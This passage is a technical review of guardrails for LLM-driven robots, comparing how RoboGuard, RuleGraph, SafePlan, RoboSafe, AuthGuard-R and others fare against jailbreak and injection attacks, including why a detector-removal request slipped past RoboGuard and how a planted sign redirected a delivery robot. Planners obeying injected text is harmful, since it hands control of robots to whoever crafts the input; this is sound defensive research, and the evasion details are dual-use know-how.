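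The mixed instructions don't quite fit this pattern. They also involve household skills and new kinds of hazard, yet RoboGuard caught nine in ten. Taheri and colleagues may have given it broader rules. Their own system uses six principles, including not damaging property and not creating or ignoring hazardous conditions, and a fair comparison would have given RoboGuard the same six. They may also have supplied a more detailed record of the scene. Long instructions also produce long plans, which have more chances to violate a specification and be rejected, including for the wrong reason. The 72 instructions that ended in neither harm nor a correct result are consistent with that.

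### A weak check, missing rules or a poor fit?

The automaton is the least likely source of failure. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their experiments to an error in the specification, as the theorem in the RoboGuard paper would predict. No outside test revealed a fault in the program that compares a plan with the formulas.

Taheri and colleagues report, however, that the root-of-trust LLM repeatedly wrote incorrect formulas. The re-run gives the fairest measure of how often these errors lead to harm on a familiar robot. They did so in about one in seventeen attacks when the attacker was uninformed and one in ten when the attacker was informed. These rates show a real weakness, but they are far too low to explain the results in the simulated home.

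Missing rules could explain more, because the original three cover only privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. A plan that floods a kitchen or ruins a laptop doesn't obviously break any of them, so a root-of-trust LLM that doesn't prohibit it is working correctly. Several of the 18 kinds of harm in RoboJailBench, such as discrimination, theft and hateful conduct, are even further from the three rules. If Wang and colleagues used the original rules, some of their 300 unsafe instructions tested the guardrail on harms its rules didn't cover.

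If missing rules were the main problem, RoboGuard should have done best on the harms its rules mention. Yeke and colleagues sort their own 90 goals into four groups, which allows a rough test. These are the RoboPAIR results, with the counts calculated from the published percentages:

| Group | Closest original rule | No guardrail | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | do not physically harm anyone | 25 of 30 (83%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
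| Permission and personal data | respect privacy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Ethical and social | none | 17 of 25 (68%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Illegal activity | partly covered | 13 of 15 (87%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

In absolute terms, the guardrail did no better on physical safety than on ethical and social harms. It did best on illegal activity, which the rules cover only in part. The groups are small, but there is no sign that the guardrail protects better against the harms its rules cover.

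The formulas may not account for all of the fall in successful attacks. RoboPAIR had tuned its prompts to get a particular kind of answer from the unguarded model. With RoboGuard in place, the model was instead asked to write a plan for a given map and list of functions. If it refused or returned something unusable, the script would presumably have recorded a blocked attack. It is unknown how many of the 120 blocked attacks were recorded for this reason.

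A poor fit between the method and the setting accounts for more of the evidence than either of the other explanations. Each RoboGuard proposition pairs a function with its arguments, so the number of propositions grows quickly once a robot can handle objects. A robot that can only go to regions and inspect objects has 30 propositions on a map with 10 regions and 20 objects. In Compound, seven of the nine skills take one argument and two take a pair, such as an object and the container it goes into. With 20 objects alone, there are up to 7 × 20 + 2 × 20 × 19 = 900 propositions, although many of them would be physically impossible. The root-of-trust LLM has to pick out the dangerous ones without knowing what the user has asked for.

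Household hazards also tend to depend on the condition of things, and the letters that the automaton reads are actions. Consider a fork and a microwave. Both are harmless until someone switches on the microwave with the fork inside. A simple formula for this is:

G(putin(fork, microwave) → G ¬switchon(microwave))

It means that once the robot has put the fork in, it must never switch the microwave on. That is safe but too strict, because it still applies after the robot has taken the fork out again. A more exact version keeps the microwave off only until then:

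G(putin(fork, microwave) → ((¬switchon(microwave) U grab(fork)) ∨ G ¬switchon(microwave)))

The symbol ∨ means "or". The formula needs its second half because "until" alone would require the robot to take the fork out. Even so, the formula covers only a fork that the robot put in itself. If the fork was inside from the start, the specification needs another formula, and the root-of-trust LLM can write it only if the world model records which objects are inside others. SPINE's graph records which objects are visible from which regions.

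The rule "never go to a region with a person in it" takes one short prohibition for each occupied region, and it stops three of the seven original behaviours. The original tests were fair for a wheeled robot that drives around and looks at things, but the root-of-trust LLM had much easier formulas to write for them than it does for a kitchen.

These problems also need different remedies. A designer can add missing rules to the list, and the tests with alternative rule sets suggest that RoboGuard can handle such additions. More rules won't help with the bottle and the drawer. The function for placing an object would need an argument for force or speed so that the automaton could distinguish a careful plan from a violent one.

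## Which attacks still got through, and why?

Harmful plans got past RoboGuard because the root-of-trust LLM had written an incomplete or incorrect specification. Ravichandran and colleagues found this in their tests. Taheri and colleagues found the same cause in theirs, for at least 13 plans, or 27 if the tracing included the white-box attack and the Gemini runs.

The table sorts the reported faults by the step at which they arose.

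| Step | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the surroundings | the hazard is not in the world model yet | a person the robot has not found |
| Deciding what is dangerous | an object has harmless and harmful uses | a hammer |
| Deciding what is dangerous | the formula covers one way to cause the harm and misses another | a gas detector that the robot may not switch off but may remove |
| Writing the formula | the formula forbids the wrong action | an oven that the robot may not turn off |
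| Writing the formula | the formula loses the order or duration in the rule | an exit that the robot should not block |
| Keeping the instruction out | the attacker's goal becomes a requirement | a detector that has to end up in a closet |
| Turning the instruction into function calls | the words that made it dangerous disappear | "violently" |

The last fault is on the planner's side of the system. Yeke and colleagues suspected this fault when reworded requests passed RoboGuard. The table leaves out harms that the designer's rules never covered. It also leaves out plans that break no safety rule but defy the operator, which *AuthGuard-R* addresses.

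Taheri and colleagues describe two failures in detail but do not count the others by type, so it is unclear which fault is most common.

### Formulas that named the wrong action

In one of the two detailed cases, the instruction combined a harmless job, putting an oven mitt on the counter, with a fire hazard, leaving the oven running with its door open. The root-of-trust LLM wrote G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot from turning the oven off. The guardrail then accepted the whole plan.

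A more suitable formula would require the robot to turn off any oven that it turns on. The two formulas give opposite results for these plans:

| What the plan does | G(¬switchoff(oven)), as written | G(switchon(oven) → F switchoff(oven)) |
|---|---|---|
| turns the oven on and leaves it on | runs | stopped |
| turns the oven on and later off | stopped | runs |
| turns off an oven that was already on | stopped | runs |

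The LLM's formula gives the wrong result for all three plans. It allows the hazard and blocks the remedy. Replanning would not help, because a second plan that ended with switchoff(oven) would fail the check.

The other case involved a carbon monoxide detector attached to an outlet. The root-of-trust LLM correctly forbade the robot to switch the detector off, but no formula forbade removing it from the outlet, which also disables it.

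According to the test's description of the robot's skills, when the robot grabs an object, the simulator records that the object is no longer in or on anything. This was a clue that grabbing the detector could disable it. RoboGuard's automaton reads only the actions, so it treats grab(detector) like any other grab. The LLM therefore has to think of every action that could disable the detector and write a formula for each. A formula about the detector's condition, such as "always attached to its outlet", would cover them all, but RoboGuard would then have to work out how each action changes the scene.

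In both cases the LLM used "always" and "not" correctly but applied them to the wrong action or to too few actions. *U-Define* (2026), a study of a planning tool in which a language model turns users' constraints into LTL, found a similar pattern. Seventeen of the errors it describes were in the names of propositions, four translations left out an "and" or an "or", and none had a wrong temporal operator.

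A robot guardrail could easily catch many of the naming errors in *U-Define*, because the wrong names were not in the correct vocabulary. A program can compare every name in a formula with the robot's function list and map. Without that check, a misspelt name could make a rule useless without anyone noticing, since a plan can never break a rule against an action that doesn't exist. But the check would not have caught the oven formula, because switchoff(oven) is a valid name.

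The detector formula resembles a different error, in which the model formalises only half of a requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a call in which the person who started it may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. The study attributes low scores of this kind to persistent failure modes, so asking the same model again may not help.

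### When the attacker's goal became a safety requirement

The detector specification contained a second, stranger fault. It required that the robot, having grabbed the detector, put it on the closet shelf, which was exactly what the attacker wanted. A formula with that meaning would be:

G(grab(detector) → F puton(detector, closet_shelf))

With this formula, the guardrail would enforce the attack. The attacker's plan satisfies the formula, but a plan that picks up the detector to clean behind it and then puts it back violates the formula unless the robot also takes the detector to the closet at some point.

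This should be very hard to cause in RoboGuard as Ravichandran and colleagues designed it, because the root-of-trust LLM never receives the user's instruction. Nothing in the safety rules, the function list or the map would normally identify a closet shelf as the proper place for a carbon monoxide detector.

Taheri and colleagues do not say whether their re-test of RoboGuard kept the instruction away from the root-of-trust LLM, though they state that the rule-writing part of their own system, RuleGraph, works without access to the instruction.

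A leak is the simplest explanation for the shelf formula. It would also explain the oven formula, since the attacker wanted the oven left on and the formula forbids turning it off. But neither case proves a leak, because the map may have had few other places for a detector, and confusing "on" with "off" is an ordinary translation error.

If the instruction did leak, some of the nine successful attacks on the mixed instructions were against a version of RoboGuard without its main protection from jailbreaks. The 9.28 percent success rate would then overstate how often the published design fails. If there was no leak, the root-of-trust LLM can write a harmful requirement without any influence from the attacker, and shielding it from the instruction does not prevent that. Running the LLM on the same map with and without the instruction would help show which explanation is right. A shelf formula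 that appeared only when the instruction was in the prompt would point strongly to a leak.

### Objects with two uses

Ravichandran and colleagues cite the hammer as an object that is hard to classify, because it is both a tool and a possible weapon. Their test robot could not pick anything up, so the harm was finding a weapon for someone. The call inspect(hammer) is the same whether the user plans to do carpentry or hurt somebody.

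Shielding makes this problem harder because the two requests differ in the user's purpose, and the root-of-trust LLM does not receive the instruction that might reveal it. A jailbreak would probably disguise the purpose anyway. The LLM therefore has to give every user the same answer, based on the map. For example, a hammer is probably a tool if it is on a workbench but is more suspicious in a school corridor.

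Suppose a fraction q of the requests to find the hammer are harmful, each harmful request that passes does damage H, and each legitimate request that the guardrail blocks costs C. Blocking is then the better policy if:

qH > (1 − q)C

If one request in a thousand is harmful, blocking all of them makes sense only if the damage is at least 999 times as bad as refusing one harmless request. Reasonable designers could disagree about whether it is, and using a more capable model can't resolve that disagreement. Some attacks of this kind will get through any guardrail that lets people look for tools.

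Conditional rules partly solve this problem for robots that can handle objects. One RuleGraph rule forbids touching a person while holding a knife, so the robot can still use the knife in the kitchen and touch people when its hands are empty. A robot that only drives and looks has no later action that such a condition could depend on.

### Rules about order and duration

Ravichandran and colleagues also report trouble with rules that depend on the order of events or how long something lasts. Duration rules are difficult partly because LTL has no measure of time.

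LTL can express order, so ordering errors come from the translation into LTL. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested language models on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one example, a calculation was to apply only until certain conditions ended it, but GPT-4o (also RoboGuard's root-of-trust LLM) left out the "until". The model also dropped an "implies" at an early stage, and its later answers built on the mistake. Early mistakes can carry through step-by-step reasoning in the same way.

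*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) measured what makes a requirement hard to translate. Success fell as the formula grew longer, as its temporal operators became more deeply nested, and as the corresponding automaton gained states. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. Judged by their formulas, "do not block the exit" is harder to translate than "never go to lab_1", because it needs an "eventually" inside an "always", while "never go to lab_1" needs only one temporal operator.

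These results seem to conflict with *U-Define*, which found no errors in temporal operators. The constraints may explain the difference. The examples in *U-Define* state the order directly, as in "before going out, do this". A safety rule such as "do not physically harm anyone" doesn't mention order, so the root-of-trust LLM has to work out that order matters and then express it.

### What step-by-step reasoning contributes

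Ravichandran and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the root-of-trust LLM's reasoning by comparing the full guardrail with versions in which the LLM wrote its formulas without reasoning through them first. They used RoboPAIR attacks in the office environment. The last column converts the rates into approximate counts.

| How the root-of-trust LLM worked | ASR | Approximate successes in 70 runs |
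|---|---|---|
| step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 3 |
| no step-by-step reasoning | 12.8% | 9 |
| no step-by-step reasoning, higher temperature | 25.7% | 18 |

Removing the reasoning tripled the attack success rate, and raising the temperature doubled it again. The automaton was the same throughout, so the change must come from the specifications. This is the most direct evidence that the root-of-trust LLM determines how many attacks get through.

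A gap as large as 3 against 9 successes would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the effect of the reasoning by itself is uncertain. The evidence for a difference between 3 and 18 is much stronger. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand if the runs were independent, although the grouping of the instructions makes the evidence somewhat weaker than that. The three results do not show how a higher temperature would affect a guardrail that still reasons step by step.

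A high temperature could be especially risky when an attacker gets several tries. If the LLM writes a new specification for each try, and each specification has an independent 5 percent chance of missing the hazard, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of five will miss it. RoboGuard usually uses a temperature of zero, which makes the specifications unlikely to vary in this way.

The ablation implies that designers should choose the root-of-trust LLM for how well it reasons about safety rules on the robot's own kind of map. This choice matters more than the choice of planner, because a correct specification will stop a planner's bad plans, but nothing in RoboGuard corrects the root-of-trust LLM's mistakes in the specification.

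A small model that runs on the robot would be cheaper and would work without an internet connection, but it may not translate rules accurately enough. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested how well small models translate requirements into LTL. Without help, Mistral-7B wrote a correct formula 7.1 percent of the time. With grammar constraints, relevant examples and other aids, 92.8 percent of its formulas were well formed, but only 38.5 percent had the right meaning, so a formula can pass every check on its form and still be wrong. The requirements were not robot safety rules, so the percentages should not carry over.

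### A person who is not on the map yet

Even a perfect root-of-trust LLM can protect only people who are included in the world model. In the physical trial where the robot found a person partway through its task, the new specification arrived in time to stop the robot from driving into them.

For the protection to work, several things have to happen before the robot reaches the person. The sensors must detect the person, the mapping software must add them to the graph, the root-of-trust LLM must write a new specification, and the robot must stop. If it travels at speed v while this happens, it covers a distance of:

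d = v(t_detect + t_map + t_spec + t_stop)

The robot must first see the person from further away than d. Wang and colleagues measured how long RoboGuard spent processing each household task, and the average was 7.59 seconds. If one new specification took that long, the robot would travel 3.8 metres during that step alone at half a metre per second, or 7.6 metres at one metre per second. The real delay could be shorter, because the time for each task may cover more than one check. The robot could wait whenever its map changes, which would remove most of the risk but make it slow in a busy building.

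Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard to keep checking as the world model changes, but that may not be enough. A formula such as G(¬goto(region_4)) rules out plans to enter the region, but if the robot is already heading there, separate software has to cancel the movement. The successful trial shows that this can work, but one trial is weak evidence that it would work with a faster robot or when a person steps out from behind a corner.

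Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that a false world model can lead to a specification that is wrong for the real scene.

### Fixes and the evidence for them

Ordinary programs could catch some faulty formulas before the guardrail uses them. One simple filter would reject any formula that requires the robot to take a particular action. It would have removed the shelf formula and kept the exit formula, which only requires the robot to do something other than go to the exit. But it would also have kept the faulty oven formula, which only prohibits something, and rejected the better one, which requires the robot to turn the oven off.

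Testing each formula on sample plans would catch more errors. The oven formula fails when tested on a plan that leaves the oven on and one that turns it off. But sample plans are hard to find for a place the robot has only just discovered. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for AI agents, notes that new domains have no reference specifications or traces, and that benchmarks pairing requirements with verified formulas and test traces do not yet exist at scale for agent safety.

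Better prompts are easier to add. In *LTLGuard*, combining grammar constraints with retrieved examples worked best for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo model, raising its share of correct formulas from 31.4 to 67.1 percent. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, breaking a requirement into parts or asking a person to resolve ambiguities also reduces errors in meaning but doesn't eliminate them. On a robot, that person should not be the one giving the instruction, because they may be the attacker. A designer could review the specifications for common situations in advance, though nobody could review a new one every time the map changes.

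A guardrail could also generate two specifications and require every plan to satisfy both. If each missed a given hazard 5 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, both would miss it 0.25 percent of the time. But there would be more false alarms. If each wrongly blocked 5 percent of safe tasks, together they would block 9.75 percent. Two specifications from the same model would probably share many errors, as the persistent failures in translation suggest, so the second should come from a different model.

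When a person appears late, a fixed template would add a rule faster than a new call to a language model. As soon as the sensors detect someone in a region, an ordinary program could add a formula that forbids the robot to go there, and the root-of-trust LLM could refine it afterwards. RuleGraph already uses templates to make one rule cover every knife in a scene, but it prepares them before the task begins, so it is only indirect evidence for a template that responds to new detections.

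The available evidence suggests that giving the guardrail camera images may not make up for gaps in the map. Wang and colleagues tested two trained safety classifiers, each at two stages and with two planners, and adding the robot's camera view weakened the defence in all eight comparisons. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked plans written by GPT-4o, adding images raised the bypass rate from 44.42 to 66.11 percent. It also lowered the share of safe instructions wrongly blocked from 21.67 to 11.71 percent, so the images seem to have made the classifier more lenient in general. A model that used images to write a specification might behave differently.

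A second, independent check has stronger support. RuleGraph examines the parts of the instruction, the goal and the plan separately, and Taheri and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on it in 97 mixed instructions. That result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3 percent. When they replaced its graph of planning steps with a single step that handled all the rules at once, two attacks succeeded. That difference is too small to mean much, so most of the protection probably comes from the stages they left unchanged. The graph did more for usefulness, since correct results fell from 81 to 65 without it. But RuleGraph uses language models to judge compliance, so replacing the automaton with it would give up the formal guarantee. A designer could instead add an independent check after the automaton.

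Checking each action just before the robot performs it would help with hazards that depend on the current state of the scene. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that does this and also reviews earlier actions, which the paper reports lets it detect actions performed out of order. When Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the planner, it cut the hazard success rate from 47.74 to 5.75 percent. But it intervened in 92.76 percent of the attacks and 91 percent of the safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between them. The robot completed only 11.33 percent of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77 percent without a guardrail.

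## Do other plan checkers hold up better against informed attackers?

RuleGraph is the only other plan checker that has clearly done better than RoboGuard against the same kind of informed attacker. In white-box tests by Taheri and colleagues, none of 70 attacks on RuleGraph succeeded, compared with 7 of 70 on RoboGuard. But Taheri and colleagues also designed RuleGraph, which uses language models instead of a formal check to judge plans. SafePlan did about as well as RoboGuard. The other checkers appear to have no published results against an attacker who could see their internal state.

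### Temporal-logic checkers built to catch mistakes

Three other systems, the Safety Chip, SELP and LogicGuard, also check a robot's actions against LTL formulas. Their designers wanted to catch a planner's accidental mistakes. Each system gets its formulas from a different source, and an attacker who can influence that source can influence the check.

The Safety Chip (Yang, Raman et al., 2024) filters out unsafe actions while the robot works. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) describes the Safety Chip's rules as static and handcrafted. An attacker who controls only the instruction can't change such rules, which is the same protection RoboGuard gets from shielding, but fixed rules also don't adapt when the robot discovers a new place.

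SELP (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes its formula from the user's command. According to Taheri and colleagues, it translates the command into LTL several times and keeps the formula that most of the translations agree on. As the planner writes the plan, an automaton blocks any next action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. RoboGuard checks only finished plans, so SELP can catch a forbidden action sooner.

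SELP's voting helps with random translation errors. If each of five translations had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, a majority would be right 94 percent of the time. But an accurate translation of a harmful command is still harmful, so SELP would need safety rules from a source other than the command to protect against a malicious user.

Neither Taheri and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues attacked the Safety Chip or SELP, and there appears to be no published jailbreak test of either.

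LogicGuard learns its formulas from experience. One language model, the actor, chooses actions, and an automaton built with Spot checks each one before the robot performs it. If an action breaks a formula, the actor has to choose again. A second language model, the critic, reads the records of completed runs and proposes new formulas of this shape:

G(condition → X action)

X means "at the next step", and the formula can require the action or, with "not" before the action, forbid it. For example, once a character in the video game Minecraft has a wooden pickaxe, a formula can stop it from making another. Experts can add safety rules by hand, but the experiments used only formulas that the critic wrote.

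Gokhale and colleagues tested LogicGuard on ordinary tasks and report no tests against attacks. On 100 simulated household tasks, the planner completed 47 percent alone and 72 percent with LogicGuard. LogicGuard's critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the gain may have come from extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 percent. Many of the failed actions were ones the game didn't allow, such as mining diamonds without the right tool, so the result is evidence of competence more than of safety.

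One part of the design would help RoboGuard. LogicGuard's propositions can describe the condition of objects as well as actions, so a single formula can cover a fork in a microwave however it got there:

G(fork_inside_microwave → X ¬switchon(microwave))

The larger vocabulary also has problems. Gokhale and colleagues found that LogicGuard's most common failures on household tasks came from propositions that weren't expressive enough. For example, if a robot has to put four plates into four boxes, with at least one plate in each, there are 24 valid arrangements, and the critic struggles to write one formula that allows them all.

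Two other features make LogicGuard in its present form a poor defence against attackers. The critic can write formulas only about conditions that occurred in a recorded run, so a new kind of harm may have to happen once before any formula covers it. LogicGuard also removes a formula that the actor has violated too many times, in case the formula is too strict. That is reasonable for formulas about wasted effort, but safety formulas would have to be exempt.

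### SafePlan and a plain language-model judge

SafePlan (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) starts by checking the user's request, which RoboGuard never reads. It works in four steps:

1. Three screening layers judge whether the request is safe.
2. A language model writes conditions that must hold before, during and after the task.
3. The planner writes a plan.
4. A final check compares the plan with the conditions from the second step.

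Taheri and colleagues tested SafePlan on the same instructions as RoboGuard. They also built a simple baseline, in which a language model judges the whole plan and the planner revises it for up to seven rounds. The table gives the number of successful attacks, calculated from the percentages they reported. Every system ran on GPT-4o except in the Gemini column.

| System | Original instructions, prepared | Original instructions, white-box | Original instructions, prepared, Gemini | Longer mixed instructions |
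|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 3 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 2 of 70 | 14 of 97 |
| RoboGuard | 4 of 70 | 7 of 70 | 7 of 70 | 9 of 97 |
| SafePlan | 2 of 70 | 6 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 5 of 97 |
| RuleGraph | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 97 |

SafePlan let through fewer attacks than RoboGuard in all four tests, but the differences were small. Under white-box attack, it let through one fewer.

SafePlan's attack success rate tripled, from 2.86 to 8.57 percent, when the attacker could see inside it. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in four. But the rate also rose for RoboGuard and the plain judge, and the three systems together went from 9 successes in 210 attempts to 17. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

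Taheri and colleagues attribute SafePlan's rise to its first step, which screens requests in layers. The white-box attacker received each layer's verdict and reasoning on the previous request. If the screening fails, the later steps offer little protection, because SafePlan writes its conditions without any further safety filter.

The request to move a carbon monoxide detector, which RoboGuard allowed, shows how this can happen. SafePlan's screening layers, the only one of its checks that assessed whether the task was safe, accepted the request. Later steps adopted the detector's new location as the goal, and the final check compared the plan with conditions that contained no safety requirement for the detector.

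Under white-box attack, the plain judge let through fewer attacks than either RoboGuard or SafePlan, even though it has no temporal logic and no screening stage. The numbers are too small to show that it is better, but this test provides no evidence that a formal check of the plan adds protection when a language model has written the specification.

The plain judge did worse on the longer mixed instructions, where 14 of 97 attacks succeeded. It handled only 18 of those instructions correctly, and SafePlan only 19, because both, like RoboGuard, accept or reject each instruction as a whole.

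### RuleGraph's staged checks

RuleGraph removes the harmful part of an instruction before it plans, and it checks for safety at several later points. Like RoboGuard, it turns general principles into rules for the scene without reading the user's instruction. It then handles each instruction as follows:

1. A language model links the objects in the instruction to objects in the world model, then splits the instruction into parts.
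2. A judge marks each part as legitimate or illegitimate in the light of the whole instruction. It also looks for legitimate parts that become dangerous in combination, and removes as few as it can.
3. RuleGraph selects the relevant safety rules, and another model writes a goal based only on the legitimate parts.
4. A judge considers what the world would be like if the robot reached that goal. If the result would be harmful, RuleGraph refuses.
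5. The planner writes a separate plan for each relevant rule, and a judge checks each plan against its rule. Failed plans go back for revision, up to seven times.
6. RuleGraph combines the plans in pairs and checks each combined plan against the rules of both, until one plan satisfies every rule.

An ordinary, deterministic program also simulates each plan, but it checks only whether the robot could physically carry out each action. For example, the robot can't pick up a cup while its hands are full.

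With eight relevant rules, the last two steps involve eight plans, then four, two and one, for a total of 15. If every plan needed all seven attempts, and each attempt took one call to write the plan and one to judge it, RuleGraph would make 210 calls to a language model, while RoboGuard makes one call per check. Most instructions should need far fewer than 210, and RuleGraph saves work by merging identical plans.

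Several stages help, as two specifications would, because a later check can catch what an earlier one missed, provided they make different mistakes. RuleGraph's stages are only partly independent. The judge that checks plans never sees the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. But GPT-4o ran every stage in the main tests, and more than one stage reads the user's instruction, so the same wording could mislead several of them. The stages also depend on each other. RuleGraph drops any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible, so if the judge wrongly accepts a harmful part, it may also drop the rule that would have blocked that part.

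RuleGraph let through none of the 70 attacks by the white-box attacker, who saw the world model, the output and reasoning of every stage before planning, and the judge's feedback on each rule. The true attack success rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, since at that rate there is about a 3 percent chance (0.95⁷⁰) that 70 independent attacks would all fail.

The true limit is probably somewhat higher because the instructions are grouped, with ten wordings of each behaviour. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 35 percent. Such agreement is less likely here than with RoboGuard, because RuleGraph reads the instruction and its verdict can change with the wording.

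The attacker may also have been poorly suited to RuleGraph. Taheri and colleagues used the same kind of automated loop against all four systems, but RuleGraph gave it much more feedback, which it may not have been able to use. They do not claim that RuleGraph can prevent every attack.

RuleGraph has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem because its judges interpret rules in ordinary language and can misjudge a plan even when the rule is correct. However, it can apply rules that depend on the state of the scene without anyone writing them as formulas.

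RuleGraph completed all 40 purely safe instructions in a separate test, so its low attack success rate doesn't come from refusing everything. With only 40 instructions, its true failure rate on safe instructions could still be as high as about 7 percent. It also handled 81 of the 97 longer instructions correctly, more than four times as many as any other system.

### RoboSafe's executable conditions

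RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, using short pieces of Python code. A vision-language model uses the camera view and a memory of earlier cases to write conditions for the current scene, such as a ban on an action while the robot is holding a knife. A Python interpreter then evaluates the conditions, and RoboSafe blocks the action if any of them indicates danger.

A second set of conditions covers order. *RoboSafe* describes three kinds, which correspond to these LTL formulas:

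| Kind of condition | Meaning | Example as an LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | take the fork out before switching on the microwave | (¬switchon(microwave) U grab(fork)) ∨ G ¬switchon(microwave) |
| Obligation | switch the stove off within two steps of switching it on | G(switchon(stove) → (X switchoff(stove) ∨ X X switchoff(stove))) |
| Adjacency | follow one action immediately with another | G(open(tap) → X close(tap)) |

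LTL can therefore express these conditions too, although the formula for an obligation grows with the number of steps it allows. The main practical difference is that RoboSafe works while the robot is acting. It can insert a missing action, such as switching off the stove, but the robot may already have carried out part of a harmful plan. In two trials with a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm only after it had picked up a knife in one and a wooden block in the other.

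RoboSafe's designers tested it with one fixed jailbreak template on three planners. With RoboSafe, the robot carried out an average of 5.22 percent of the hazardous instructions, compared with 86.89 percent without a guardrail. The rates for the three planners were 4.00, 6.33 and 5.33 percent, which are consistent with 12, 19 and 16 successful attacks in 300 instructions each, or 47 in 900.

This was a weak test of resistance to jailbreaks, because the unguarded robots carried out 84.11 percent of the same kind of instructions even without the jailbreak template. The template raised that figure by less than three percentage points. The experiment mainly measures how well RoboSafe recognises household hazards.

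RoboSafe's checks are only partly independent of the jailbreak prompt. The RoboSafe paper attributes the guardrail's resistance to reasoning from observations and recent actions, which it describes as independent of that prompt. However, the guardrail's model derives the conditions about order from the user's instruction, and RoboSafe also uses the instruction to search its memory. RoboGuard, by contrast, keeps the user's text away from its root-of-trust LLM.

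Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails and measured the lowest hazard success rate, 5.75 percent, for RoboSafe. But RoboSafe also intervened in 91 percent of safe instructions, and a guardrail that stopped 91 percent of episodes at random would have cut the hazard success rate to about 4.3 percent. RoboSafe's low rate in this comparison is therefore almost no evidence that it can distinguish harmful actions from safe ones.

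Robots guarded by RoboSafe completed 89 percent of safe tasks in the *RoboSafe* paper, but 11.33 percent in the test by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different planners, and Wang and colleagues ran RoboSafe on text alone, although it is designed to use camera images too. Images made the trained classifiers in their comparison more lenient, so leaving out images could have made RoboSafe stricter, but nobody has tested this.

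The studies also report different speeds. RoboSafe's designers report that checking and performing an action takes 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 without the guardrail. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 22.81 seconds of guardrail processing per task. The 0.15-second figure may leave out much of the time the language model spends writing conditions.

In the same comparison, a simpler guardrail struck a better balance between stopping hazards and allowing safe instructions. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a trained safety classifier, checked the text of the instruction before planning. It cut the hazard success rate to 20.10 percent, compared with 23.85 percent for RoboGuard, and blocked only 2.68 percent of safe instructions. However, all the attacks targeted the planner. An attacker could also adapt the text to evade the classifier, and the comparison didn't test this.

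### Safe plans that nobody authorised

Every checker discussed so far tests whether a plan is dangerous, but a harmless plan can still be the wrong one. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a robot ordered to deliver a package to Room 101. Its camera picks up a sign redirecting deliveries to Room 103, and the planner changes the destination. The route is clear, nobody is in danger, and the plan breaks no safety rule. But the operator never authorised a delivery to Room 103, so whoever put up the sign now controls where the package goes.

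The paper calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking. A plan P counts as a hijack if it meets three conditions:

executable(P) = 1, safe(P) = 1, authorised(P) = 0

A better safety specification doesn't help, because the plan already satisfies it. AuthGuard-R therefore adds a second gate, which checks each action against a mission that the operator has approved. The mission lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, along with the robot's identity and an expiry time. The operator signs it with a cryptographic key, so any later change makes the signature invalid. The robot acts only if both gates accept:

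run(action) = authorised(action) ∧ safe(action)

Text from a camera, a microphone or a document can influence what the planner proposes, but it can't change the signed mission. The gate is an ordinary program. Its designers prove that an attacker can get an unauthorised action accepted only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same digital fingerprint. Both are practically impossible with modern cryptography. The proof assumes that the mission is correct and that the program checks it correctly.

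A temporal-logic guardrail could enforce the same limit with G ¬goto(room_103). However, RoboGuard has no basis for generating that formula, because the shielding that protects it from jailbreaks also keeps the user's legitimate request from its root-of-trust LLM. A signed mission could supply that request without exposing RoboGuard to unverified text.

*AuthGuard-R* defines black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers but gives no separate results for them. The experiments used fixed templates and one automated loop. In that loop, a second language model used the planner's response to revise the attack, so the attack adapted to the planner but not to the gate.

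In 240 trials, the planners proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109. Its decision did not depend on the planner's ability to refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, followed the injected instruction in 23 of 120 trials, and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120.

The 109 rejections are far fewer than 109 independent tests, because the gate is deterministic and the attacks covered only six kinds of change. Whenever a planner proposes the same change under the same conditions, the gate gives the same verdict. The planners never proposed using a capability that the mission hadn't granted. A separate set of 11 hand-built attacks did cover this kind of unauthorised action, and the two gates together stopped all 11. They also accepted 7 legitimate actions, which is too few to show that the gate rarely obstructs legitimate work.

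An early trial exposed the same weakness as in RoboGuard. The designers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission. Because the gate's formal check of authority covers only what the mission states, it accepted an unauthorised return. It rejected the same action once they added the condition.

AuthGuard-R also protects against a different attacker from the one in the RoboGuard tests. It assumes the operator is honest and somebody else is tampering with what the robot sees or reads. A malicious operator can sign a harmful mission, and only the safety gate can stop it. The experiments used a simple trial version of that gate, and the designers leave tests with RoboGuard to future work.

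### Which results are comparable

The table lists the strongest attacker each system has faced in these studies. Wang and colleagues' result for RoboSafe has its own row because their test differed so much from the designers' own.

| System | Type of check | Strongest attacker tested | Result | Sample |
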